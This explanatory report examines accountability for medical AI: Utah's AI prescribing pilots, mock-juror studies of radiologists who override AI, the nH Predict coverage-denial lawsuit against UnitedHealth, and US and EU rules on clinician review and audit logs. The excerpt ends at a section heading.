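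The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected in April that it had learned of the agreement only after the fact, and asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) pointed out that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. This was a good answer for phase one, but it doesn't address whether 5–10% sampling would be enough later. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy researcher, also raised the concern that vendors may change a tool substantially after approval without the same scrutiny.

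Utah has since applied staged review to new prescriptions. In a Nolla Health pilot that began in October 2026, an AI chooses among eight acne creams and gels. A physician reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out and for the next 400 afterwards, then at least 10% each month, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). A physician chosen by the licensing board oversees the reviews, which makes them less dependent on the company than Doctronic's reviews are.

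### Tools missing from the inventory

Most hospitals have no state agreement that tells them what to monitor. The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, issued guidance on 17 September 2025 to try to fill that gap (CHAI, 2025). The guidance asks hospitals to monitor the quality of their AI tools continuously and to report AI safety events voluntarily, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Joint Commission issues AI guidance for healthcare organizations*. It also asks them to assess risk and bias. HAP's *5 Fast Facts* (2025), from Pennsylvania's hospital association, adds that hospitals should have a formal governance team with expertise in AI.

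Yoo, Ratican and colleagues point out in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* that the guidance is not binding. A patient's lawyer might still cite the guidance as evidence of what a careful hospital does.

A hospital can monitor only the tools it knows about. Kevin Dunnahoo, who audits health-care technology for the consultancy Protiviti, considers unapproved or "shadow" AI the biggest current problem, according to IT Brew's *How to prepare for a healthcare AI audit*. Many hospital boards now want a yearly review of which AI the hospital uses and how the hospital controls it, and an inventory of approved tools provides only part of that information.

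Some security products scan a hospital's network traffic for signs of AI use, such as a clinician opening an unapproved chatbot. But Dunnahoo says many tools can't detect AI-enabled glasses that a doctor connects to a personal phone's hotspot. Auditors therefore also check how the hospital watches for unapproved AI and whether it has told staff which AI tools they may use.

Even when a hospital detects unapproved chatbot use, it may have little to add to the decision record. If a doctor asked a chatbot about the man on the surgical ward, the network log might show the site and the time, but not the question or the answer. The conversation might still be in the doctor's personal account, but a doctor who had broken hospital policy would have a reason not to mention it. Hospitals would probably learn more by offering an approved chatbot that logs its conversations, and by making it easy and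 safe for staff to note in the chart when they have used something else.

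## How mock jurors judge a doctor who disagreed with the AI

Even doctors who use only approved tools have a reason to be wary of logs, because a log can show exactly when a radiologist dismissed an AI warning that turned out to be right. The court rulings on audit logs don't involve AI, so the best evidence of how jurors might react comes from experiments in which people judged an invented lawsuit.

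### Five versions of the same mistake

A team led from Brown University asked 1,334 US adults to judge a radiologist in a malpractice case. Of these, 652 read about a missed brain bleed in a stroke patient, and 682 read about a missed lung cancer that led to delayed treatment and death. Participants answered a single question, which Cheng and Shroff (2025) report in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*: "Did the radiologist meet their duty of care to the patient?" Answering no meant siding with the plaintiff.

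The researchers randomly gave each participant one of five versions, which differed only in the information about AI. The radiologist missed the abnormality in all of them. The paper appeared in the journal NEJM AI in May 2025, and AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports the share of participants who sided with the plaintiff in each version.

| Version | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
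|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI also missed it; participants learned its false omission rate was 1% | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it; participants learned its false discovery rate was 50% | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the AI made the same mistake as the radiologist, support for the plaintiff was not significantly lower than without AI. When the AI found the abnormality the radiologist missed, support was about 17 percentage points higher than without AI in the brain bleed case and 13.5 points higher in the cancer case. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, calls this an "AI penalty" in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). Part of the penalty is defensible, because a warning gives a radiologist more reason to look again.

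The error rates clearly helped the radiologist in the brain bleed case. In the cancer case, they shifted opinion in the same direction, but only by about six or seven points. With roughly 136 readers per version, chance could easily produce gaps of that size.

### What the two error rates mean

The false discovery rate is the share of an AI's positive results that are wrong. The false omission rate is the share of its negative results that are wrong. These invented figures for 1,000 scans produce the same two rates as in the experiment:

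| AI's result | Bleed | No bleed | Total | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50 / 100 = 50% (false discovery rate) |
| Normal | 9 | 891 | 900 | 9 / 900 = 1% (false omission rate) |

The surgical ward's deterioration model has a false omission rate of 1.4%, which is the risk of deterioration after a low score. Its false discovery rate is 84%, because 97 of the 115 patients who scored 40 or more did not deteriorate.

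A high false discovery rate doesn't necessarily mean a tool is bad. The tool in the table catches 50 of 59 bleeds and wrongly flags only 5% of normal scans. If a hospital used it where only 10 in 1,000 patients had a bleed, its false discovery rate would rise to about 86%, even though the tool hadn't changed.

Participants treated the 50% rate as a reason for leniency, but it could equally support the plaintiff. Because half of the flagged scans do show a bleed, a doctor about to give a drug that worsens bleeding has a strong reason to ask a colleague to check a flagged scan.

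The researchers suspect that hearing about the AI's mistakes made participants more forgiving of a radiologist's mistakes too. That would explain why error rates of 1% and 50% both helped the radiologist. Participants may not have reasoned about the numbers at all. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein suggests that people may start with "magical thinking about AI" and expect more accuracy than it can deliver.

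Lawyers could also argue about which mistakes to count. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* examines using AI to rule out cancer on screening mammograms. Among 85,220 mammograms that the AI would have ruled out, 223 showed cancer, a false omission rate of 0.26%. Radiologists had also missed 82 of those cancers, and excluding those 82 reduces the rate to 0.17%.

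A court may give either figure limited weight. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* says judges are reluctant to accept population statistics as proof of what caused one person's injury. A defence lawyer would use an error rate to show how seriously a radiologist should have taken a flag, rather than what caused the injury, but the judge would probably still want evidence about the scan itself.

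### Reading the scan before seeing the AI's result

The same team then tested whether the radiologist's way of working affects the verdict. Their 2025 preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, describes a study of 282 participants. The final version appeared in Nature Health in March 2026. In the scenario, a 50-year-old arrives at an emergency department with stroke symptoms. An AI correctly flags the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist sees no bleeding. The patient receives t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug, and suffers irreversible brain damage.

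Among participants who read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, already knowing the AI's result, 106 of 142 (75%) sided with the plaintiff. Among those who read that the radiologist had interpreted the scan without AI, then again with the AI's result, and had reached the same conclusion both times, 74 of 140 (53%) did (P = 0.0002). AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) points out that the lower figure is close to the result for a radiologist without AI, though that comparison is between two separate groups of participants.

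Jurors were more lenient toward the radiologist who read the scan twice and still missed the bleed than toward the one who read it once. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, the study didn't explore why. The first reading may have convinced jurors that the radiologist had formed an independent opinion, or two readings may have sounded more careful than one. The experiment can't separate these explanations because no participants judged a radiologist who looked twice after seeing the AI's result. It also doesn't show whether a double reading would make jurors more lenient when the AI misses the bleed too.

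Participants in the experiment learned about both readings from the text. In a real case, the radiologist would need evidence of both, and an ordinary audit log might show that someone opened the scan twice without showing what they concluded the first time. A better log would show that the radiologist opened the scan at 14:02 and saved a first reading of "no bleed" at 14:05, and that the software displayed the AI's result only after that. The software would have to lock the first reading once it was saved. It would also have to hide the AI's result until the first reading was locked, which is difficult if flagged scans automatically move to the top of the radiologist's list.

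Bernstein thinks each practice must weigh the time it takes to read every scan twice against the lower legal risk. For a possible stroke, where treatment is urgent, even a few extra minutes could harm the patient.

### Accepting or rejecting advice on treatment

Other researchers have found a similar penalty in cancer treatment, though it depends on what the AI recommends. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave US adults a scenario about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a nonstandard dose five times as large, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed her in every version. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

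Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with US adults and extended it to German adults and physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The table shows the average ratings.

| AI's advice and doctor's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
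|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Nonstandard dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

Every group was harder on the doctor who rejected advice to give the standard dose, which is not surprising, since that doctor had departed from both normal practice and the AI's advice. Legal scholars had expected giving the usual treatment to be the safe choice, but a doctor who did so after the AI advised a nonstandard dose got no clear benefit from it.

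Tobia and colleagues point out that the AI's advice was wrong whenever the doctor accepted it and right whenever the doctor rejected it. On average, participants were therefore kinder to a doctor who followed bad advice than to one who rejected good advice. Among US adults, the penalty for rejecting standard advice fell from 1.90 points in 2020 to 0.71 in 2023. Attitudes may have changed, but the two samples may also have differed in other ways.

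Participants in all these experiments answered online after reading a short description. They didn't deliberate with other jurors or hear opposing experts, who might have explained why a careful doctor would reject the AI's advice. The Brown team's two experiments covered only radiology. The direction of the penalty is fairly consistent across the studies, but its size in a real courtroom is unknown. Most malpractice claims settle before a jury hears them, although lawyers consider a jury's likely reaction when they negotiate.

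### What to record with a disagreement

An audit trail viewer that displayed only "AI: abnormal; radiologist: normal" would give a reviewer much the same information that the participants who judged the radiologist most harshly had. The record should also include the radiologist's reason for the override and the tool's error rates as the hospital knew them at the time.

A useful reason for disagreeing with the AI cites something a reviewer can check. "Flagged area is calcium, unchanged since the March scan" lets another radiologist compare the two scans, while "clinical judgment applied" gives them nothing to check. None of these experiments tested whether a written reason changes jurors' minds.

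The viewer could also show how often similar overrides had been correct, because lawsuits arise only from the ones that go wrong. If a radiologist correctly dismisses all 50 false alarms in the table of 1,000 scans but wrongly dismisses one real bleed, the court case would be about the missed bleed, even though 50 of the 51 overrides were right. Such figures could also count against a radiologist who dismissed flags too readily.

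### Whether doctors defer to protect themselves

A fuller record could make doctors more reluctant to disagree with the AI. *Radiologist burnout* reports that some hospitals already keep AI findings permanently with the images. It also cites a survey in which more than 52% of breast imaging specialists named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. A psychiatrist interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* asked, "how do we defend that in court if something goes wrong?"

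Grayson Baird, who worked on both of the Brown team's juror experiments, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you". The radiologist's caution then leads to unnecessary scans and anxiety for patients.

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, tested whether keeping a record makes this worse. Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. The AI results were fake and included eight false alarms and four missed cancers. Before each session with AI, the researchers told the radiologists whether the AI's results would stay in the patient's file. In one session the AI also drew a box around anything suspicious.

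| Radiologists' error | No AI | AI results deleted | AI results kept | AI results kept, with box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering a CT after a false alarm | 51.4% | 80.5% | 86.0% | 80.5% |
| Ordering no CT when the AI missed a cancer | 2.7% | 26.7% | 33.0% | 20.7% |

The AI's mistakes caused most of the radiologists' additional errors, and keeping the AI's results added a few more. The difference between kept and deleted results was statistically significant for false alarms (P = 0.03) but not for missed cancers (P = 0.13). The analysis covered only five radiologists, so each session had 40 readings of the false-alarm X-rays. The difference amounts to about two of those readings. The radiologists also knew they couldn't be sued over a research exercise, so the effect may be larger in practice.

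Bernstein and colleagues present deleting the AI's results as one way to reduce the harm from incorrect AI. This is a poor choice for a hospital that may have to explain its decisions, because it destroys evidence and the benefit is small and uncertain. In the same experiment, error rates were as low or lower when the AI drew a box and the hospital kept the results, though the session with the box always came last, so practice may have helped.

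Doctors don't always defer to AI. In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) gave 372 Danish primary care physicians invented cases of possible urinary tract infection. The physicians then saw either an AI prediction or the result of a familiar urine dipstick test. The researchers had made the two equally accurate. The AI prediction changed the physicians' estimates of the chance of infection 41% less than the dipstick result did, and about a third of the physicians largely ignored the AI.

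However, the physicians responded to a positive AI result about as much as its accuracy warranted and gave too little weight only to a negative one. They prescribed antibiotics more often after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick. Huang and colleagues think physicians failed to recognise that the negative AI result was more informative than the negative dipstick. Defensive doctors might also treat when the AI detects an infection and often when it doesn't, but the experiment did not test that motive.

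The timing of a prompt for the doctor's reason may matter too. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) had 96 physicians diagnose ten written cases, see advice from GPT-5.2 and then decide whether to revise their answers. Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made almost no difference to accuracy (59.6%, against 59.2% in the control group). Reminding them of their responsibility when they disagreed with the AI raised accuracy to 71.7%. Each group had only 24 physicians. Those who received these reminders also changed their answers more often than the control group, so the benefit could disappear or reverse if the AI's advice was bad.

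A compulsory box for reasons could have a similar drawback. If it appears only when a doctor overrides the AI, agreeing becomes quicker as well as legally safer. Busy doctors may also paste the same defensive sentence into every box, from which a reviewer would learn very little. For decisions that can wait a minute, a hospital could instead ask for a one-line opinion in every case before the AI's result appears. Every doctor would then do the same initial work, and only those who disagreed with the AI after seeing its result would need to add a reason.

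## The nH Predict lawsuit over coverage denials

In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, a federal lawsuit in Minnesota, the two sides disagree about whether doctors or a prediction tool called nH Predict decided when to stop paying for patients' care. The families of two patients who had died filed the case in November 2023, and more plaintiffs have since joined. As of early December 2026, no court had decided who was right.

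Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in May 2022. According to the complaint, as summarised in Medscape's *UHC Accused of Using AI to Skirt Doctor Orders, Deny Claims*, he spent a month in a nursing facility before his doctor ordered physical therapy. Two and a half weeks later, his insurer decided he could safely go home, although a therapist's notes described his muscles as paralysed and weak. He lost his appeal and stayed in the facility until he died about a year later, at a cost of about $150,000. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group admits the fractures, some therapy in early July 2022 and the lack of coverage after the denial, but denies most of the rest, often for lack of information.

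### What the tool predicts

Lokken had a Medicare Advantage plan, which provides the benefits of Medicare, the federal health insurance that mainly covers older Americans, through a private insurer. The insurer contracts with the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) and may check whether care is medically necessary, either before the care starts (prior authorization) or during a stay.

The case concerns post-acute care, which patients typically receive after leaving hospital, either at home, in a rehabilitation hospital or in a skilled nursing facility. Medicare covers a stay in a skilled nursing facility only if the patient needs skilled nursing or therapy every day and cannot practically get it elsewhere. A patient who still needs therapy, but only twice a week, may therefore lose coverage.

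naviHealth has managed post-acute care for UnitedHealthcare's plans since July 2019, and UnitedHealthcare's parent company bought it in 2020. Its tool, nH Predict, compares a patient with earlier patients. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), it estimates:

- how long the patient will stay in the nursing facility
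- how much therapy the patient will receive there, and how much function the patient may regain
- how much help from caregivers the patient will need after discharge
- how likely the patient is to go back to hospital
- where similar patients went when they left.

In a hypothetical case, an 82-year-old woman is in a nursing facility after a hip fracture. The tool predicts a stay of 17 days and a return home with help from her daughter. Medicare's rule depends on whether she will still need daily skilled care on day 17, which the forecast doesn't establish, even if it is a good one.

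### Two accounts of a denial

The two sides summarise their positions in a joint filing, the *Amended Rule 26(f) Report* (2025). The plaintiffs allege that nH Predict is the main factor in how much care a patient receives, and that UnitedHealth makes its nurses and physicians follow the tool "precisely". They also allege in the complaint that UnitedHealth disciplined and dismissed staff who departed from its predictions.

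According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*, internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted number of days. The target presumably applied to an average over many patients, since 1% of a 20-day stay is less than five hours. Such a target could put heavy pressure on staff without fixing any one patient's discharge date.

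UnitedHealth says that only physicians deny coverage. About 1,500 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals, review continuing stays and can approve care. A coordinator who can't establish that more care is necessary refers the case to one of about 122 medical directors, all licensed physicians, who review the patient's clinical information and decide.

UnitedHealth Group says the medical directors do not rely on nH Predict. It says the coordinators use the tool to plan discharge, for example by arranging home care, and to help set the date of the next review. According to the company, coordinators stopped using it for prior authorization in May 2023, and naviHealth does not use it for rehabilitation hospitals or long-term acute care hospitals.

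Both accounts could be partly right. Suppose the woman's coordinator schedules a review for day 16 because the tool predicted a 17-day stay. The coordinator doubts that she still needs daily therapy and refers the case to a physician, who denies further coverage without seeing the prediction. If the tool had predicted 24 days, she might have had another week before the same review. The physician made the decision, but the prediction affected when anyone considered ending her coverage, and a record of only the physician's part would not show that.

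### Why the contract claims depend on who decided

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the plaintiffs' seven claims because the Medicare Act overrides them. To decide those claims, the court would have had to judge matters that federal law governs, such as whether patients were entitled to more benefits and whether the clinical decisions were reasonable.

Two claims survived, for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith. Both depend on UnitedHealthcare's "evidence of coverage", the document that sets out a plan's terms. It states that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" make decisions about members' care, and the court has to determine whether the company kept that promise.

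The lawsuit therefore isn't a direct test of whether the denials were justified. UnitedHealthcare may have kept its promise if a physician independently made a poor decision, and may have broken it if software ended someone's coverage, even on the right day. The wording is also ambiguous, because a care coordinator is arguably "clinical services staff".

The plaintiffs' main theory of damages is that members overpaid for their insurance because they paid for a review process they did not get (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026). That loss would be the same whether or not a particular denial was medically correct.

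### The order of 9 March 2026

UnitedHealth objected to many of the plaintiffs' requests for evidence, arguing that the surviving claims were narrow. Magistrate judge Shannon Elkins of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ruled on the requests in her *Order* (2026).

| Subject | What UnitedHealth must produce | What it need not produce |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews of nursing-facility claims | Policies, procedures and training since 2017; documents that discuss or analyse nH Predict | Papers on other facilities, or on compliance with general medical standards |
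| The tool | How it works, its goals and expected benefits, whether its designers meant it to supplant physicians' decisions, and who developed it | Source code, data, rules and the medical guidelines behind it |
| Purchase of naviHealth | Papers on handling post-acute claims and on projected savings | General figures on revenue, profit and company value |
| Investigations | Government inquiries into nH Predict or other AI in post-acute claims | Internal investigations of other algorithms and AI tools |
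| Staff incentives | Performance, pay and discipline records for care coordinators and medical directors | Disciplinary records for all other naviHealth staff |
| Oversight | The AI review board's papers on nH Predict, and its members' names | – |
| People involved | Contact details for staff who decided to end coverage for 300 class members; names of those who trained staff to use the tool | Contact details for the thousands of other staff involved |

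UnitedHealth argued that documents from before July 2019 were irrelevant because it had not yet started using nH Predict. Elkins disagreed, because older documents could show whether its practices changed when it started using the tool.

Excluding the source code makes sense in a dispute over who made the coverage decisions, since code can't show whether a physician read a prediction. But without the data and rules, the plaintiffs can't rerun the tool on Lokken's details or test how accurate it was for patients like him. They will depend on whatever predictions naviHealth saved at the time.

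A design memo that proposed using the tool to replace physicians' reviews would be strong evidence of intent, but it wouldn't prove what a medical director did with one patient's file in July 2022.

UnitedHealth also argued that coordinators' performance targets were irrelevant because coordinators can't deny care. The order requires the company to produce them anyway. The targets are relevant because coordinators choose which cases reach a physician and when, so pressure on them could produce more denials even if every physician decided independently.

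### The case by December 2026

UnitedHealth had 21 days to comply but needed longer. InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* reports that the company blamed the volume of data and the difficulty of collecting records going back nearly nine years. In May, Elkins (2026) granted a further short extension in *Order Granting Defendants' Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time*. William Hull, one of the plaintiffs, died in February, according to *Plaintiffs' Memorandum in Support of Unopposed Motion for Substitution of Party* (2026).

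At a hearing on 1 September, Elkins let UnitedHealth add a defence against the overpayment theory under the filed-rate doctrine, which generally bars lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota also gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts and asked both sides to propose later dates for other deadlines (*Minute Entry*, 2026).

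*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026), issued in May before that hearing, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for approval of a class action. Fact discovery would end in March 2027, and the case would be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. If those dates slip, a jury could be considering the 2022 denial of Lokken's coverage in 2028.

Other insurers face similar lawsuits. One accuses Humana of using nH Predict to deny care. In another, patients suing Cigna over automated denials asked a California court on 30 October 2026 to approve a class of 3 million people, according to *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026).

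### What denial rates can prove

The plaintiffs rely partly on *Refusal of Recovery*, a 2024 report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Medicare Advantage plans ‘intentionally using prior authorization to boost profits’*, the report found that UnitedHealthcare denied 10.9% of prior authorization requests for post-acute care in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. The 2022 rate was about three times the company's denial rate for all types of care.

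In the March order, Elkins cites the report as confirming that the denial rate more than doubled after UnitedHealthcare began using naviHealth and nH Predict. This made the older documents relevant, but it is weak evidence that the tool caused the increase. naviHealth started work in July 2019, so the figures for 2020 to 2022 include no earlier period for comparison. The figures also cover prior authorization, whereas Lokken lost coverage during a stay.

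UnitedHealthcare was also automating other parts of the process. By December 2022, it had a working group on using machine learning to predict which denials patients would appeal successfully, according to Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealth, CVS and Humana increasingly deploy AI and deny post-acute care claims*. The company said the report mischaracterised its practices and ignored CMS criteria that require greater scrutiny of post-acute care.

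*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, published in June 2026 by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), examined requests for admission to nursing facilities in June 2024. naviHealth denied 14% of the requests it handled, compared with 11% for insurers that did their own reviews and 9% for other contractors. When patients appealed naviHealth's denials, insurers reversed 97% of them.

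In *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*, LeadingAge, an association of aging-services providers, treated these reversals as errors by algorithms or AI tools. But if UnitedHealth's account is true, coordinators had stopped using nH Predict for such requests 13 months earlier, and the errors had another cause. Insurers may also have reversed some denials to avoid outside review. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*, an unresolved appeal goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there can lower a plan's star rating. Even so, a 97% reversal rate is a strong reason to distrust the initial reviews, whether people or software were responsible.

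The complaint's best-known figure, a 90% error rate for nH Predict, is the share of appealed denials that were later reversed. The plaintiffs also say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and 9,980 would go unappealed. Patients who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't, so the error rate for all denials is likely lower than 90%.

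### Proving that a person decided independently

Records of individual reviews would be much better evidence than denial rates. Suppose that on day 16 a physician signs the denial for the woman with the hip fracture, and her coverage ends on day 17, as the tool predicted. Her family says the physician merely approved the prediction.

The insurer might begin by showing what was on the physician's screen. If the software never displayed the prediction to medical directors, the physician couldn't have copied it from there, but could still have received it in another form, such as a line in the coordinator's referral reading "expected discharge day 17". If the prediction was on the screen, the physician may still have ignored it.

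A record of how long the physician spent on the review is more useful to the family than to the insurer. The complaint against Cigna alleges that a system called PxDx let its doctors deny claims in batches at a rate of about one a second, which is too fast to read a patient's notes. A long review proves much less, because the physician may have left the file open during a phone call or spent twenty minutes looking for reasons to support the predicted date.

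Like an audit log in a malpractice case, a list of the documents the physician opened is better evidence of what the physician didn't open than of what the physician read. Suppose that morning's therapy note says the woman can't climb the three steps to her front door. If the physician never opened it, the insurer would struggle to claim that it had reviewed her case individually. The record should also list the documents that were available but unopened, because otherwise a reviewer can't tell what the physician missed.

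Written reasons are the best evidence of judgment if they cite something another doctor can check, as a radiologist's reason for an override does. The reason "Walks 60 metres with a frame and needs therapy twice a week, which she can get at home" applies Medicare's rule to this woman. It could still be a rationalisation of a date someone had already chosen, or a language model could have written it. An investigator could look for identical wording in other patients' files and check whether the physician saved the reason before the denial went out.

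The match between predicted and actual dates is the hardest evidence to interpret. Coverage might end on the predicted day because staff obey the tool, but a tool that forecasts recovery accurately would produce the same match. So would the scheduling that UnitedHealth describes, because a physician can deny only the cases that come up for review. A fairer test would compare patients who were in similar condition on the same day of their stay but had different predictions, as in these invented figures:

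| Predicted stay | Patients reviewed on day 16 | Denied further coverage | Denial rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 days | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| 24 days | 200 | 30 | 15% |

If therapists had rated the two groups as equally able, this gap would be strong evidence that the predictions were influencing decisions. It wouldn't be conclusive, since the tool might pick up real differences that the ratings missed, such as whether a patient lives alone. It also wouldn't show whether the prediction changed the decision in the woman's own case. At the lower rate, 30 of the 120 patients with the shorter prediction would have lost coverage anyway, and she could be one of them.

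To make this comparison, investigators would need the predictions for patients who kept their coverage as well as for those who lost it. The proposed class includes only people who were refused benefits, so class members' files wouldn't be enough.

An insurer that wanted to prove in future that its physicians judge independently of the tool could borrow the locked first reading from radiology. The physician would record whether the patient still needs daily skilled care before seeing any predicted date. The log should also include the review date the tool suggested, the date the coordinator chose and the coordinator's reason for any difference. If coordinators almost never changed the suggested date, their control over the schedule would be mostly nominal.

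### What the patient receives

CMS requires nursing facilities to give patients a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage before their Medicare coverage ends. Patients have to decide whether to appeal before seeing the detailed reasons, because they get the Detailed Explanation of Non-Coverage only after appealing. The plaintiffs also say UnitedHealthcare broke a promise in the plan's terms to give a written explanation when it refuses a request.

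The complaint alleges that naviHealth told its staff not to share nH Predict reports with patients or their doctors because the reports were proprietary. According to the plaintiffs' witness list, Jackie Martin, whose estate is one of the plaintiffs, heard about the tool from a social worker at a nursing facility.

Sending the detailed explanation with the first notice would take little extra work if the physician had already written a specific reason. The explanation could also state whether a prediction had influenced the review date. The woman's family could then point out the three steps at her front door while she was still in the facility, instead of waiting for a lawsuit.

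### Laws that require a clinician to decide

California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, took effect on 1 January 2025. It allows AI to assist with an insurer's review but not to decide whether care is medically necessary, according to Tobey, Birrane and Kopans (2024) in *A Look At Calif.'s New AI Law For Health Insurers*. A licensed physician or another qualified health professional must make that decision. Fenwick's *California’s SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review* adds that the law appears to cover reviews before, during and after care, and that it includes disclosure and audit requirements.

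Brown and Grimm (2025), in *Healthcare AI 2025*, say that the law forbids insurers to deny, delay or modify care based "solely" on AI and calls for them to document clearly how they reached a decision. The documentation is important because of the word "solely", which also appears in European limits on automated decisions. Without this documentation, an insurer could point to a physician's signature on every denial, and a patient could not find out whether the physician had done more than sign.

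SB 1120 might not have helped Lokken even if he had lived in California. The Medicare Act overrode most of his estate's claims, and it could also override SB 1120 for Medicare Advantage plans. A separate federal rule bars those plans from relying on an algorithm instead of the patient's own circumstances.

Other states are also passing laws that require human review, according to Mondaq's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026). CMS itself has begun using AI to help decide whether traditional Medicare should pay for certain services, through a pilot called WISeR that started in six states in January 2026. CMS says licensed clinicians determine every recommendation not to pay. In March the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued CMS for records of the pilot's safeguards and performance, alleging that the agency had not answered its request for them.

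## European law on logs, explanations and evidence

Three European Union laws help people find out how software influenced a decision about them. The AI Act requires logs and instructions for high-risk AI systems. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits decisions that software makes on its own and entitles people to an explanation of those decisions. The new Product Liability Directive lets courts order a manufacturer to hand over evidence.

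In an invented case, a 52-year-old woman comes to an emergency department on 6 March 2029 with nausea and pain between her shoulder blades. The triage nurse enters "nausea" as her main complaint. Software then ranks the 14 people waiting by urgency and puts her eleventh, and the nurse accepts the order. Almost four hours later a doctor finds that she is having a heart attack, which leaves her with permanent heart damage. The hospital bought the software as a new product on 1 October 2028, late enough for all three laws to cover it.

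### Logs, instructions and oversight

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the logs should help people identify risks, notice substantial modifications and monitor the system once it is in use.

The Act sets minimum contents only for logs of remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the match. The Act has no such list for triage software, so a vendor might argue that it can log faults and version changes without logging each patient's rank.

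Even a log that records every rank could leave out what matters most in a dispute. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and versions are inadequate because many serious failures come from how people and AI share work. The woman's log might show that she was ranked eleventh but not whether the nurse considered moving her up.

A hospital that uses an AI system is a "deployer" under the EU AI Act. According to *Article 26* on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, deployers must keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 19 gives the provider, here the vendor, the same duty for the logs it controls. If the software runs on the vendor's servers, the hospital may have no logs to keep.

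Vendors must keep a system's documentation for much longer. Article 18 sets the period at ten years after the system goes on the market, as Flux Point Studios, a software company, points out. In 2035 a court could therefore still read how the vendor designed and tested the software, but it might find no record of what happened on the evening of 6 March 2029.

Article 13 requires instructions for use, which overlap with the model descriptions that US regulators are about to stop requiring. The instructions must give the system's accuracy and any foreseeable circumstances that could reduce it. They must also explain how to collect and read the logs, where relevant, and describe performance for particular groups of patients "when appropriate".

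Article 14, on human oversight, requires vendors to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine. The hospital has to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. However, a working override button is not evidence that an overseer considered using it.

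### Which patients can ask for an explanation

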